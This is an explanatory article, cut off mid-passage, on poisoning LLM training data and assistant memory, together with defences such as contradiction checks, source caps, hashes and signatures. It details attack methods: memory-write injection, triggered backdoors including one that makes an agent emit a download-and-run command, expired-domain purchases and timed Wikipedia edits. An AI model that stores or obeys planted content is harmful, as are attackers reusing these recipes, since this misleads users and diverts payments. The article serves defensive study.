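# Data and model poisoning of LLM systems: contradiction checks, source limits and signed authorship as defences

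## Where poisoning enters an LLM system, and three ways to resist it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its context, the text it receives when it answers. The context holds the user's question, any accompanying documents and, in many assistants, facts saved from earlier conversations. Poisoning means planting content in the training data or in that saved memory so that the system later behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker often doesn't need to break into anything, because strangers wrote much of the text that models learn from and assistants save.

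### From a web page to the model's weights

Developers first train a model on a very large body of general text, in a stage called pretraining. Much of this text comes from the web, where a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, downloads pages. The developer's software strips out each page's layout, discards duplicates and obvious junk, and adds what remains to the pretraining corpus. During training, the model predicts each successive fragment of a page, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights very slightly to make that text more probable. The page's influence is stored in the same weights as that of everything else in the corpus, so the model contains no separate record of the page that someone could later find and delete.

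Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, which fits the model to a task or a style of answering. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a risk list from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), names pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding as targets. Embedding converts text into lists of numbers so that software can compare passages by meaning. The entry also mentions two techniques that depend on timing. In split-view poisoning, a dataset consists of web addresses, and the attacker changes the content at an address (by buying a lapsed domain, say) after the dataset's curator has looked at it and before other people download it. In frontrunning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before someone takes a scheduled copy, so that volunteers have no time to undo the edit.

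Some poisoning makes a model worse or more biased in general. Poisoned training data can also teach a model a backdoor, which is behaviour it shows only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The trigger might be an odd phrase that no ordinary user would type. OWASP points out that this kind of change is hard to find by testing, because the model can behave exactly as before until the trigger appears.

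### From an email to a later answer

Retraining is expensive, so developers often leave the model's weights unchanged and supply fresh information when a question arrives. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages close in meaning to the question and places the best matches in the context with the question. A memory store is a database in which an assistant keeps facts, preferences and past results. It typically works in much the same way, except that the assistant adds to it as it works. Each stored item is called an entry, and adding or changing one is called a write.

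Suppose a company's accounts department uses such an assistant, and its memory store holds a supplier's bank account number, ending in 4471. An attacker wants the company to pay into an account ending in 9920 instead. He sends an email that looks like a routine notice of new bank details. An employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's emails, which brings the attacker's email into the context. The assistant classes bank details as worth keeping and writes an entry with the new number to the memory store. The conversation ends, and the email drops out of the context. Three weeks later, the employee asks for help with a payment to the supplier. The retrieval software finds the entry because it concerns that supplier, and the assistant fills in the account number ending in 9920.

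*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traces the same chain from a manipulated web page. The assistant summarises the page into a memory entry. Days or weeks later, in a different session and perhaps on a different task, that entry steers which tool the assistant uses. A detector that examines one exchange at a time cannot observe both the summarising and the later tool choice.

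*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a memory system as M = (S, W, R). S is the store, W is the function that turns the context into an update of the store, and R is the function that returns a subset of the entries for a given query. The attacker has to cause a write through W, control what it writes, and have R return that entry in a later session. Dash and colleagues find several weaknesses that help the attacker. An LLM receives instructions and data as one continuous sequence, with no structural boundary between them. When text from several sources shares the context, the model cannot reliably tell which passage came from which source. And in most systems, nothing checks what the model decides to save before it reaches the store.

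A bad entry is much easier to remove than a bad influence on the weights, provided somebody notices it. OWASP's advice on training data includes keeping user-supplied information in a vector database (a store that software searches by embedding), so that developers can correct it without retraining. This protects the weights, but it also moves the untrusted text to a place where one write can take effect the next day.

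### How memory poisoning differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model will process, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user or the developer. The attacker can type the instructions into the system (direct injection) or leave them in a web page, document or email that an assistant will read (indirect injection). The effect ordinarily ends with the session, so an attacker who wants to repeat it must get the text into the context again. Memory poisoning, as Dash and colleagues stress, needs only one successful write to affect later sessions.

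The two often go together because injecting an instruction to remember something is an obvious way to cause a memory write. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding such instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button opened the reader's assistant with a pre-filled prompt telling it to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. According to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you*, Microsoft's researchers collected 50 distinct prompts from 31 organisations in 14 industries over 60 days. They counted attempts, so the figures don't measure how many assistants stored the instruction.

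OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by one of the Cisco researchers behind the finding, describes MemoryTrap, an attack on Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. A developer copied a code repository, the assistant noticed missing packages and suggested installing them, and the developer approved. The installation carried a payload into the assistant's persistent memory and its global hooks, which are scripts that can run on every interaction. The payload also influenced the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model gives the most weight. From there it could shape the assistant's behaviour in other projects and after reboots. Anthropic's fix, in version 2.1.50, removed user memories from the system prompt.

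An entry can also do harm without containing any instruction. A filter that searches for suspicious commands would not flag "The supplier's account ends in 9920", for example. Dash and colleagues report that existing prompt-injection defences only partly cover memory poisoning.

### The official categories

OWASP covers poisoning through training in LLM04:2025, an entry in the previous edition of its LLM Top 10. OWASP (2026) issued a new edition on 3 August 2026, in which data and model poisoning is fifth, according to SC Media. Invicti, a security vendor, gives the new number as LLM05:2026 in its summary, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). OWASP (2025) covers memory in a separate list, published in December 2025, for agentic applications, which plan and act through tools as well as answer questions. The relevant entry is ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning.

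The US nonprofit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, which lists AI Agent Context Poisoning as AML.T0080. It has two sub-techniques, Memory and Thread, although Help Net Security calls all of it "Memory Poisoning". Thread covers malicious instructions that affect a single chat thread for as long as it lasts. A thread may run over several sessions, and in a shared channel one person's message can affect the answers everyone else gets. So prompt injection ends with the session only if each session starts with a clean context.

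### Three defences

A contradiction check compares a proposed entry with the stored ones and stops the write if they disagree. With 4471 already stored for a supplier, it would stop an entry that gives 9920 for the same supplier. The check is one kind of write-time gate, which decides whether to store, hold back or reject a proposed entry. Because it tests only for conflict with stored entries, it is only as reliable as those entries.

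A source limit restricts how much any one source or channel can affect what the system does or treats as true. For example, the company might treat new bank details in an email as a proposal, and take the account number used for payments only from its own supplier register. In training, a developer might cap the share of documents from any one website. Such limits depend on telling sources apart. In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many independent sources and so gets a separate allowance for each.

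Signed authorship verifies who wrote an entry. Software attaches a cryptographic proof of origin to the entry and checks it at the write, at retrieval or both. This gives the system reliable provenance, a record of the entry's source and the channel through which it arrived. If the company accepts bank details only with the finance manager's signature, an entry the assistant made from a stranger's email fails the check, however plausible it reads.

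Banking and software distribution have long used signatures and limits on authority. Applying them to an assistant's memory is recent, and many of the published tests come from 2026 preprints in which designers tested their own defences.

### Hashes, HMAC tags and digital signatures

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always produces the same code, but changing 4471 to 4472 in the text produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same SHA-256 code. Someone who noted an entry's hash last month can therefore compute it again today to check whether even one character has changed. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an attacker who can alter both the entry and the hash stored beside it can replace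 the old hash with one that matches the altered entry.

An HMAC tag (the letters stand for hash-based message authentication code) closes that gap with a secret key, a long random number. The software combines the key with the entry and hashes twice:

tag = H( (K ⊕ a) ‖ H( (K ⊕ b) ‖ entry ) )

H is the hash function, K is the key, and a and b are fixed, published constants. The sign ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Without K, nobody can feasibly compute the right tag for an altered entry. The checker recomputes the tag with the same key and compares the two, so anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If the company's server holds the key, a valid tag shows that the server processed exactly this entry, but not who gave it the text.

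A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys instead. The author signs with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Working out the private key from the public one is infeasible, so people who can check signatures can't use the public key to forge them. If each principal (a user, tool or program with its own identity) has a separate private key, a valid signature shows whose key signed an entry. It doesn't prove that the key's owner signed it, because anyone who steals the key can make valid signatures too.

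None of these codes shows that a statement is true. The finance manager can sign a false account number because she is dishonest or because somebody fooled her, and the signature verifies in both cases. A signature on a correct account number also remains valid after the supplier moves to another bank, so the system needs some other record to detect that the entry is out of date.

### Five variants of the supplier example

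The attacker's aim is the same in four of these cases, and in the remaining one there is no attacker at all.

1. An outsider overwrites the entry. The store holds 4471, and an email from an unknown address leads the assistant to replace it with 9920. All three defences have something to work with: a conflict, a source with no standing and a missing signature.

2. The first entry ever stored is false. The company has only just taken on the supplier, and the attacker's number arrives before the real one. Nothing in the store contradicts 9920. When the supplier's real number turns up a week later, it is the real number that a contradiction check stops.

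3. A genuine change arrives by email. The supplier really has moved to another bank, and its clerk writes to say so. A check that compares only the account numbers finds the same conflict as in the outsider's overwrite. If the defence blocks the change, the company pays into a closed account, or an employee has to pick up the phone and confirm the number.

4. An attacker hijacks a colleague's account. The new number comes from the right person, with the right permissions and, if the account gives access to the signing key, with a valid signature. Dash and colleagues leave this attacker out of their study. They assume an outsider who cannot act as a user, and they exclude stores that several users share.

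5. The assistant summarises a false web page into its own note. The page gives 9920 as the supplier's account, and the assistant saves the number in its own words. The store now shows the assistant as the author, which is correct, and a signature with the assistant's key would be valid. This is laundering: untrusted content passes through a trusted intermediary and appears to come from a trusted source. Wording can add to the effect, since, as Lin and colleagues observe, a summariser with every right to write can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. To discover that the number began on a stranger's page, the company would need the note's lineage, the record of the earlier items from which it derives.

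## Poisoned documents in pretraining data: two experiments

A poisoned web page enters pretraining among billions of others, so the main question about this route is how many such pages an attacker needs. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus. In 2024, for instance, Yiming Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated attacker 0.1% of the training data. On that assumption, large models are safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to supply more poisoned text. To make up 0.1% of a corpus of 12 billion tokens (the fragments of text a model processes, often a short word or part of a longer one), an attacker needs 12 million tokens. For a corpus of 260 billion, the attacker needs 260 million.

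Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, challenged the assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, examined whether a backdoor from pretraining still works after a developer turns the model into an agent that issues commands on a computer. Both papers are preprints, and they share two authors, Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando, so the second isn't a fully independent check on the first.

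### A backdoor that produces gibberish

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 study of how to get the best model from a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each setting with three different random seeds, for a total of 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

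Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model with this backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish, so an attacker could make it useless on any text containing the phrase. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse them.

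To measure success they used perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is according to a language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

N is the number of tokens in the text, and p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) is the probability of the i-th token given those before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because text with an increase that large was noticeably degraded.

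The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. It also succeeded with 500 documents but failed with 100. Souly and colleagues tested no number between 100 and 250, so the threshold for this attack lies somewhere in that range.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, from which the shares follow:

- 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens
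- 600M model: 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% of the training data
- 13B model: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the training data

The largest model thus trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and still learned the backdoor from the same number of poisoned documents. More clean text might dilute the poison, but larger models also learn more from each example, so the two effects may offset each other. The runs with half and double the data help to separate these effects because they vary the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed. Across that fourfold range, too, the outcome depended on the number of poisoned documents.

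### Other behaviours, and fine-tuning

Gibberish is a crude effect, so the researchers also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published its weights from many points in training. They resumed training from the halfway point on mixtures of clean and poisoned text, with 0.1% to 5% of the text poisoned. They measured the attack success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the model does what the attacker intended. This rate was similar for models that had processed the same number of poisoned samples, whatever the percentage of poisoned text.

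How the poisoned samples were distributed made some difference. Training processes text in batches and adjusts the model's weights once per batch. When many poisoned samples fell into the same batch, the model needed more of them to learn the behaviour, perhaps because learning it takes a certain number of separate adjustments. Souly and colleagues consider such clustering unlikely in a real attack, where the poisoned samples would be thinly scattered.

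They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed the request. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service, the language-switching backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at each of three dataset sizes. They fitted a formula to those results:

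success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

In this formula n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Solving for β gives

β = [ ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/success rate) ] ÷ (−ln 0.9)

Dataset size enters the formula only through a double logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required number of poisoned examples by about five, at any target success rate. The formula describes little beyond these runs, and the researchers warn that other formulas would fit the data. The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, mattered much more. Lowering it across the range they tested raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

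### What later training removes

Developers normally keep training a model after it has trained on poisoned data, and this can weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining the poisoned Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The German backdoor's success rate started near 100% in every version and declined slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. In the Llama experiments, poisoned examples at the very start of fine-tuning had almost no effect after 100,000 clean examples.

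More targeted training worked faster. The researchers fine-tuned a poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. But these examples taught roughly the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples so well. Ordinary safety training teaches refusal, so it might have the same effect on a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. It would probably help less against a backdoor with an unrelated purpose.

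Souly and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive later training as inconclusive, and they did not test a realistic sequence of such training themselves. In 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived fine-tuning, while those that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues found in the same year that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but they had planted them by fine-tuning after pretraining.

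### A backdoor in a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues, half of them in Anthropic's fellowship programme and the other half at Anthropic itself, ran the whole sequence. They built models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to the design of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They trained each from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text, with poison mixed in. Three further stages used only clean data:

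1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples of good answers, a large part of them command-line tasks.
2. Preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, in which the model learns to favour the safer answer of each pair.
3. Reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks, in which software checks the result and rewards commands that work.

The resulting agent turns a request such as "find the files changed this week" into a command. The planted behaviour was to output one fixed command that downloads and runs a script from an address the attacker controls. The attacker could replace the script at any time without changing the model again. The researchers searched the agents' output for the command but did not run it. A second language model judged that more than 93% of the sampled commands would have worked.

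They compared two ways of writing the poison. A demonstration is an invented conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant answers with the malicious command. A declaration is ordinary-looking prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer, that presents the link between trigger and command as a fact. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both kinds, on thousands of technical topics and in dozens of styles, so that the models would learn the link rather than one particular wording.

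They also compared two kinds of trigger. One was a sequence of rare characters that never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. The other was any file path containing the folder name "anthropic". Such paths could already exist on Anthropic employees' computers, so an attacker targeting those staff would not need to plant a trigger once the model is in use. All the paths in the experiment were invented, and the test paths did not appear in the poisoned documents.

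Each test used about 1,000 prompts, and the agent answered each prompt 32 times. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of the 32 answers contained the command, on the reasoning that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. With declarations making up 0.1% of the corpus, the results after the last training stage were as follows (averages of three runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets):

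| Model size | File-path trigger, 32 attempts | Rare-string trigger, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) |
| 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) |
| 4B | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |

On a single attempt, the 4B agents produced the command 50.9% of the time with a file path and 1.8% of the time with the rare string. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each attempt, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts (1 − 0.982³² ≈ 0.44). Only 10.5% did, so the successes must be concentrated in a small share of the prompts.

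The clean stages did little to remove the backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the 4B models' rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Directly after pretraining, it had averaged only 30.2% and varied greatly between runs. Hu and colleagues attribute the low figure to freshly pretrained models not having learned the layout of a conversation with an agent. The backdoor appeared once clean fine-tuning had taught them that layout.

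Demonstrations did much worse, reaching 3.2% with file paths and 0.0% with the rare string in the 4B agents. The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches a habit of answering, which later conversations overwrite, while a declaration teaches something more like a fact, which clean examples of good commands don't contradict. That explanation is plausible but untested. It would be a problem for developers, because a filter can look for planted conversations much more easily than for a false sentence in a changelog.

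### The clean-input controls

An agent might produce a download command for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, so the study needed comparisons. Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command, even on prompts with a trigger. Poisoned models produced it in 0.0% of answers to 300 ordinary command-line requests. They produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to the rare-string prompts when the trigger was removed or replaced with a harmless identifier. The poisoned models also scored about the same as the clean ones on general benchmarks, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at 4B, so a developer's usual tests of ability would not have revealed the backdoor.

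These controls support the rare-string result better than the file-path result. Hu and colleagues report no test of the same file-path requests with a different folder name, so it is unclear how far the folder name alone sets off the command. Those requests were for help with setting up machines, where downloading and running a script is a normal step. The rare string accompanied unrelated chores such as listing files, and the researchers had removed any chore that involved downloading or installing. Part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the tasks rather than the triggers.

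### Lower doses

For smaller amounts of poison, the study used single runs with declarations, the rare string and the 4B model. With 0.1% poison, the run scored 20.0% over 32 attempts and about 4% on a single attempt. With 0.01% (50,000 documents), these figures fell to 0.8% and 0.04%. With 0.0005% (2,500 documents), they were 1.4% and 0.07%, or 14 prompts in 1,000 and roughly 22 answers in 32,000. The same tasks without the trigger scored 0%. Hu and colleagues attribute the apparent rise between the two lowest doses to noise.

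Additional single runs used a corpus matched to each model's size, at 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens. With 250 poisoned documents, no model produced the command. With 50,000 and the rare string, the 1.7B model reached 20.8%, although the main runs at that size averaged 4.0% with about ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger corpus. Either the smaller corpus made the attack easier or results vary widely between runs, and one run is not enough to tell which.

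### Comparing the two experiments

The studies used similar amounts of poison at their lowest effective doses. In the first, 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens is 500,000 tokens, or 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment totalled 420,000 tokens.

| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 600M to 13B | 0.6B to 4B |
| Training text in main runs | Grows with the model | 100B tokens at every size |
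| Planted behaviour | Gibberish | One fixed command |
| Later clean training | None in the main runs | Three stages |
| Lowest effective dose | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | 2,500 documents, 500,000 tokens (one run) |
| Result at that dose | Perplexity rises by over 200 in all sizes | 1.4% of prompts, in 32 attempts |

The two results in the last row measure different things. Almost any nonsense raises perplexity, whereas the agent had to reproduce an exact command after three more rounds of training. The low 1.4% is therefore not evidence against the claim that poisoning takes a near-constant number of documents. The failure of 250 documents in the agent study also doesn't contradict the success of 250 in producing gibberish, because the agent study's documents were much shorter and contained only about 50,000 tokens in total.

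The main agent runs could not test the constant-number claim. They all used a corpus of 100 billion tokens, so a given number of poisoned documents was always the same percentage, and the effects of the two could not be separated. The runs did isolate model size from the amount of text, whereas the gibberish experiment changed both together. The backdoor grew stronger in larger models, but the number of training tokens per parameter also fell, from 167 in the smallest model to 25 in the largest.

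Neither experiment shows what would happen in a frontier model. The largest model had 13 billion parameters in one experiment and 4 billion in the other, and Hu and colleagues describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger. They expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe in those models, but they are extrapolating from three sizes. Developers of large models also often train them on selected high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and neither study tested whether a backdoor survives this stage. The gibberish result covers a wider range of sizes, but it gives little evidence about subtler behaviour or about what remains after a commercial developer's full training sequence.

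### From a comment section to a corpus

Both teams put their poison straight into the training data. A real attacker would first have to get it past the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this for comments posted on other people's web pages. To avoid harming real sites they simulated the attack, replacing existing comments in a saved copy of the web with their own text and running the pages through the filters of a public pretraining corpus. They then multiplied three probabilities:

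0.034 (the page has comments) × 0.719 (the comment survives text extraction) × 0.055 (the page survives filtering) ≈ 0.0013

With a 0.13% chance per page, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 poisoned documents, and most of those pages would have no comment section. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider it feasible with automated posting. Their estimate favours the attacker in some respects. It assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, although moderators and spam filters would stop some posts. The planted comments also averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain only a small fraction of the poison in the 250 documents of the gibberish experiment. However, comments spread over thousands of sites would stay under a limit on how much text a developer accepts from any one site.

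Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish-type poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims written as natural prose. The experiment with the clearest evidence that a small, fixed number of poisoned documents is enough used gibberish-type poison, which rewriting would probably remove. Declarations in prose might survive rewriting more easily, though nobody has tested this on the agent study's documents.

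Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned them on clean data. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, and the two largest kept less than 15%. This appears to conflict with the agent study, where larger models had the stronger backdoor after clean training, but that backdoor was a command tied to a trigger rather than a general preference. It also became fully visible only after fine-tuning, whereas Graf and colleagues measured what remained of a bias already visible after pretraining. The effect of model size on persistence may depend on what the attacker plants.

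### Attempts outside the laboratory

People are already trying to poison training data, mostly in protest against AI. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes Poison Fountain, a project that started in January 2026 with the declared aim of damaging AI systems. It gives website owners links to faulty computer code, which they can hide in their pages for crawlers to collect. An anonymous source told the news site The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Landymore reports no effect on any model and leaves open whether developers can filter the code out.

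Another campaign centres on r/poisonAI, a Reddit forum that also began in January 2026 and had 45,000 subscribers, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Members post invented facts in the hope that AI companies will train on them. In June, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes answers to search queries, repeated the forum's false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes this as the language model absorbing the posts. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company had taken no action against the forum because it is clearly satire.

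The details suggest that the answer came from web search rather than training. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49, and that DuckDuckGo fixed the result after concluding that someone had deliberately tricked the feature. The forum's story gave 7 June as the date of death, and the database dates the incident to 25 June, 18 days later. That is very little time for a developer to collect new text, train a model on it and release the model, but a search engine can find a new page within hours.

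The same doubt applies to a case in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, where the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who published a page of invented claims about his own skill at eating hot dogs. In less than 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claims. Despite Schneier's title, that speed suggests the chatbots had looked the page up. None of these cases shows that a model's weights changed. Showing that would require asking the question again with web search switched off, and ideally also asking an older model whose training ended before the page existed.

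## Source limits and signatures for training data and model files

An outsider can get text into a training corpus by posting comments on other people's pages. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two other ways to reach a corpus, both of which target datasets that developers already use. The paper passed peer review at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and led several dataset maintainers to change their practices.

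### Expired domains and timed edits

Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many large image datasets publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each instead of the images themselves. Each user then downloads the images separately. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys an expired domain on the list and so controls what later users download from it.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked which expired domains were for sale in ten datasets that list images by web address. At July 2023 prices, less than $60 a year would have given an attacker control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset. That is roughly 41,000 images in LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million captioned images. An attack can succeed with far fewer. The researchers trained a model that matches pictures with text on a private copy of LAION-400M, in which they had replaced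 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) for each picture they wanted the model to mislabel. The model gave 60% of those pictures the wrong label the researchers had chosen. In a similar test, about 90% of the harmless pictures they targeted set off a filter for sexual content.

They also bought six expired domains per dataset and logged incoming requests, returning only an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already poisoned them this way and found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was using it to show advertisements.

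Language models rely more on Wikipedia, which supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an early language model from Google. To get a malicious edit into a snapshot before volunteers reverse it, an attacker has to know when the software will copy the article. The software copies the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. This takes nearly a day and follows a fixed order, so an article copied five hours into the last snapshot will be copied about five hours into the next. Carlini and colleagues could therefore usually predict the time to within 30 minutes. They also found that about 32% of the edits that volunteers reversed had stood for more than an hour. From these two results, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median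 of 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and their estimates ignore Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive IP addresses, so a real attacker would achieve less.

### What a stored hash can detect

A maintainer can block split-view poisoning by publishing a SHA-256 hash of each item next to its address. The user's software hashes whatever it downloads and discards anything that doesn't match.

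Hashes don't protect against a well-timed Wikipedia edit. The false sentence is already in the article when the software takes the snapshot, so any hash of the snapshot is computed from the poisoned text, and every later download matches it. A page that was malicious from the start passes the hash check for the same reason.

Defending against frontrunning requires changing the timing of snapshots instead. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a malicious edit would have about a 10% chance (2.5 ÷ 24) of being live when its article was copied. They also suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying corrections from trusted moderators before release. They estimate that moderators catch 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. Both measures work less well for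 articles with little activity and for small language editions, and an attacker with many accounts can keep restoring a removed edit. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues mention no change to the snapshots.

Checking hashes also rejects many harmless images. The researchers had a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, and downloaded it again in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize, crop or recompress images, and any such change alters the hash. A user who enforced the hashes would lose two-thirds of the dataset. A perceptual hash, which gives similar-looking images similar codes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image whose code matches the original's.

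By the 2024 version of the paper, six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, had published SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers had also added an option to check the hashes to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION-400M's maintainers left the check optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

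### A cap on each source

A developer could restrict how much one person can contribute, which hashes and delays don't do, by capping the share of training text from any one source. For example, the cap could be 0.001% of all tokens per web domain. In the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents averaging 1,680 tokens each were enough for the attack to work at every model size tested.

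| Corpus | Allowance per domain | Poisoned documents that fit | Domains needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 120,000 tokens | 71 | 4 |
| 260 billion tokens | 2.6 million tokens | 1,547 | 1 |

In the smaller corpus, the cap limits one domain to fewer than the 100 documents that failed to create a backdoor in that experiment. In the larger corpus, the same percentage cap allows about six times as many documents as the attacker needs. This is because the cap allows more documents per domain as the corpus grows, while the number needed for a backdoor stays roughly the same.

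Capping each domain at 120,000 tokens, whatever the size of the corpus, would solve that problem. The attacker would need four domains at either size, which is still cheap. The developer would also lose a lot of good text. Wikipedia made up 1.5% of the Pile, a public corpus for training language models, and a cap of 0.001% of the corpus would keep only 1/1,500 of Wikipedia's text. A developer would therefore have to exempt large, useful sites, many of which let anyone post. Counting each account on those sites as a source brings back the Sybil problem, because an attacker can open more accounts.

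### Separate models and a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a limit that doesn't depend on identifying sources. Their method, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), splits the training set into k parts and trains a separate model on each. The k models vote on each question, and DPA returns the most common answer. A hash of each document's content determines its part, so adding or removing other documents can't move it to another part.

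One poisoned document reaches one part and can corrupt at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the correct answer to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by two. Suppose the correct answer has n₁ votes, the runner-up has n₂, and the attacker adds r documents, each corrupting a different model. The correct answer still wins if

n₁ − r > n₂ + r, which means r < (n₁ − n₂) ÷ 2

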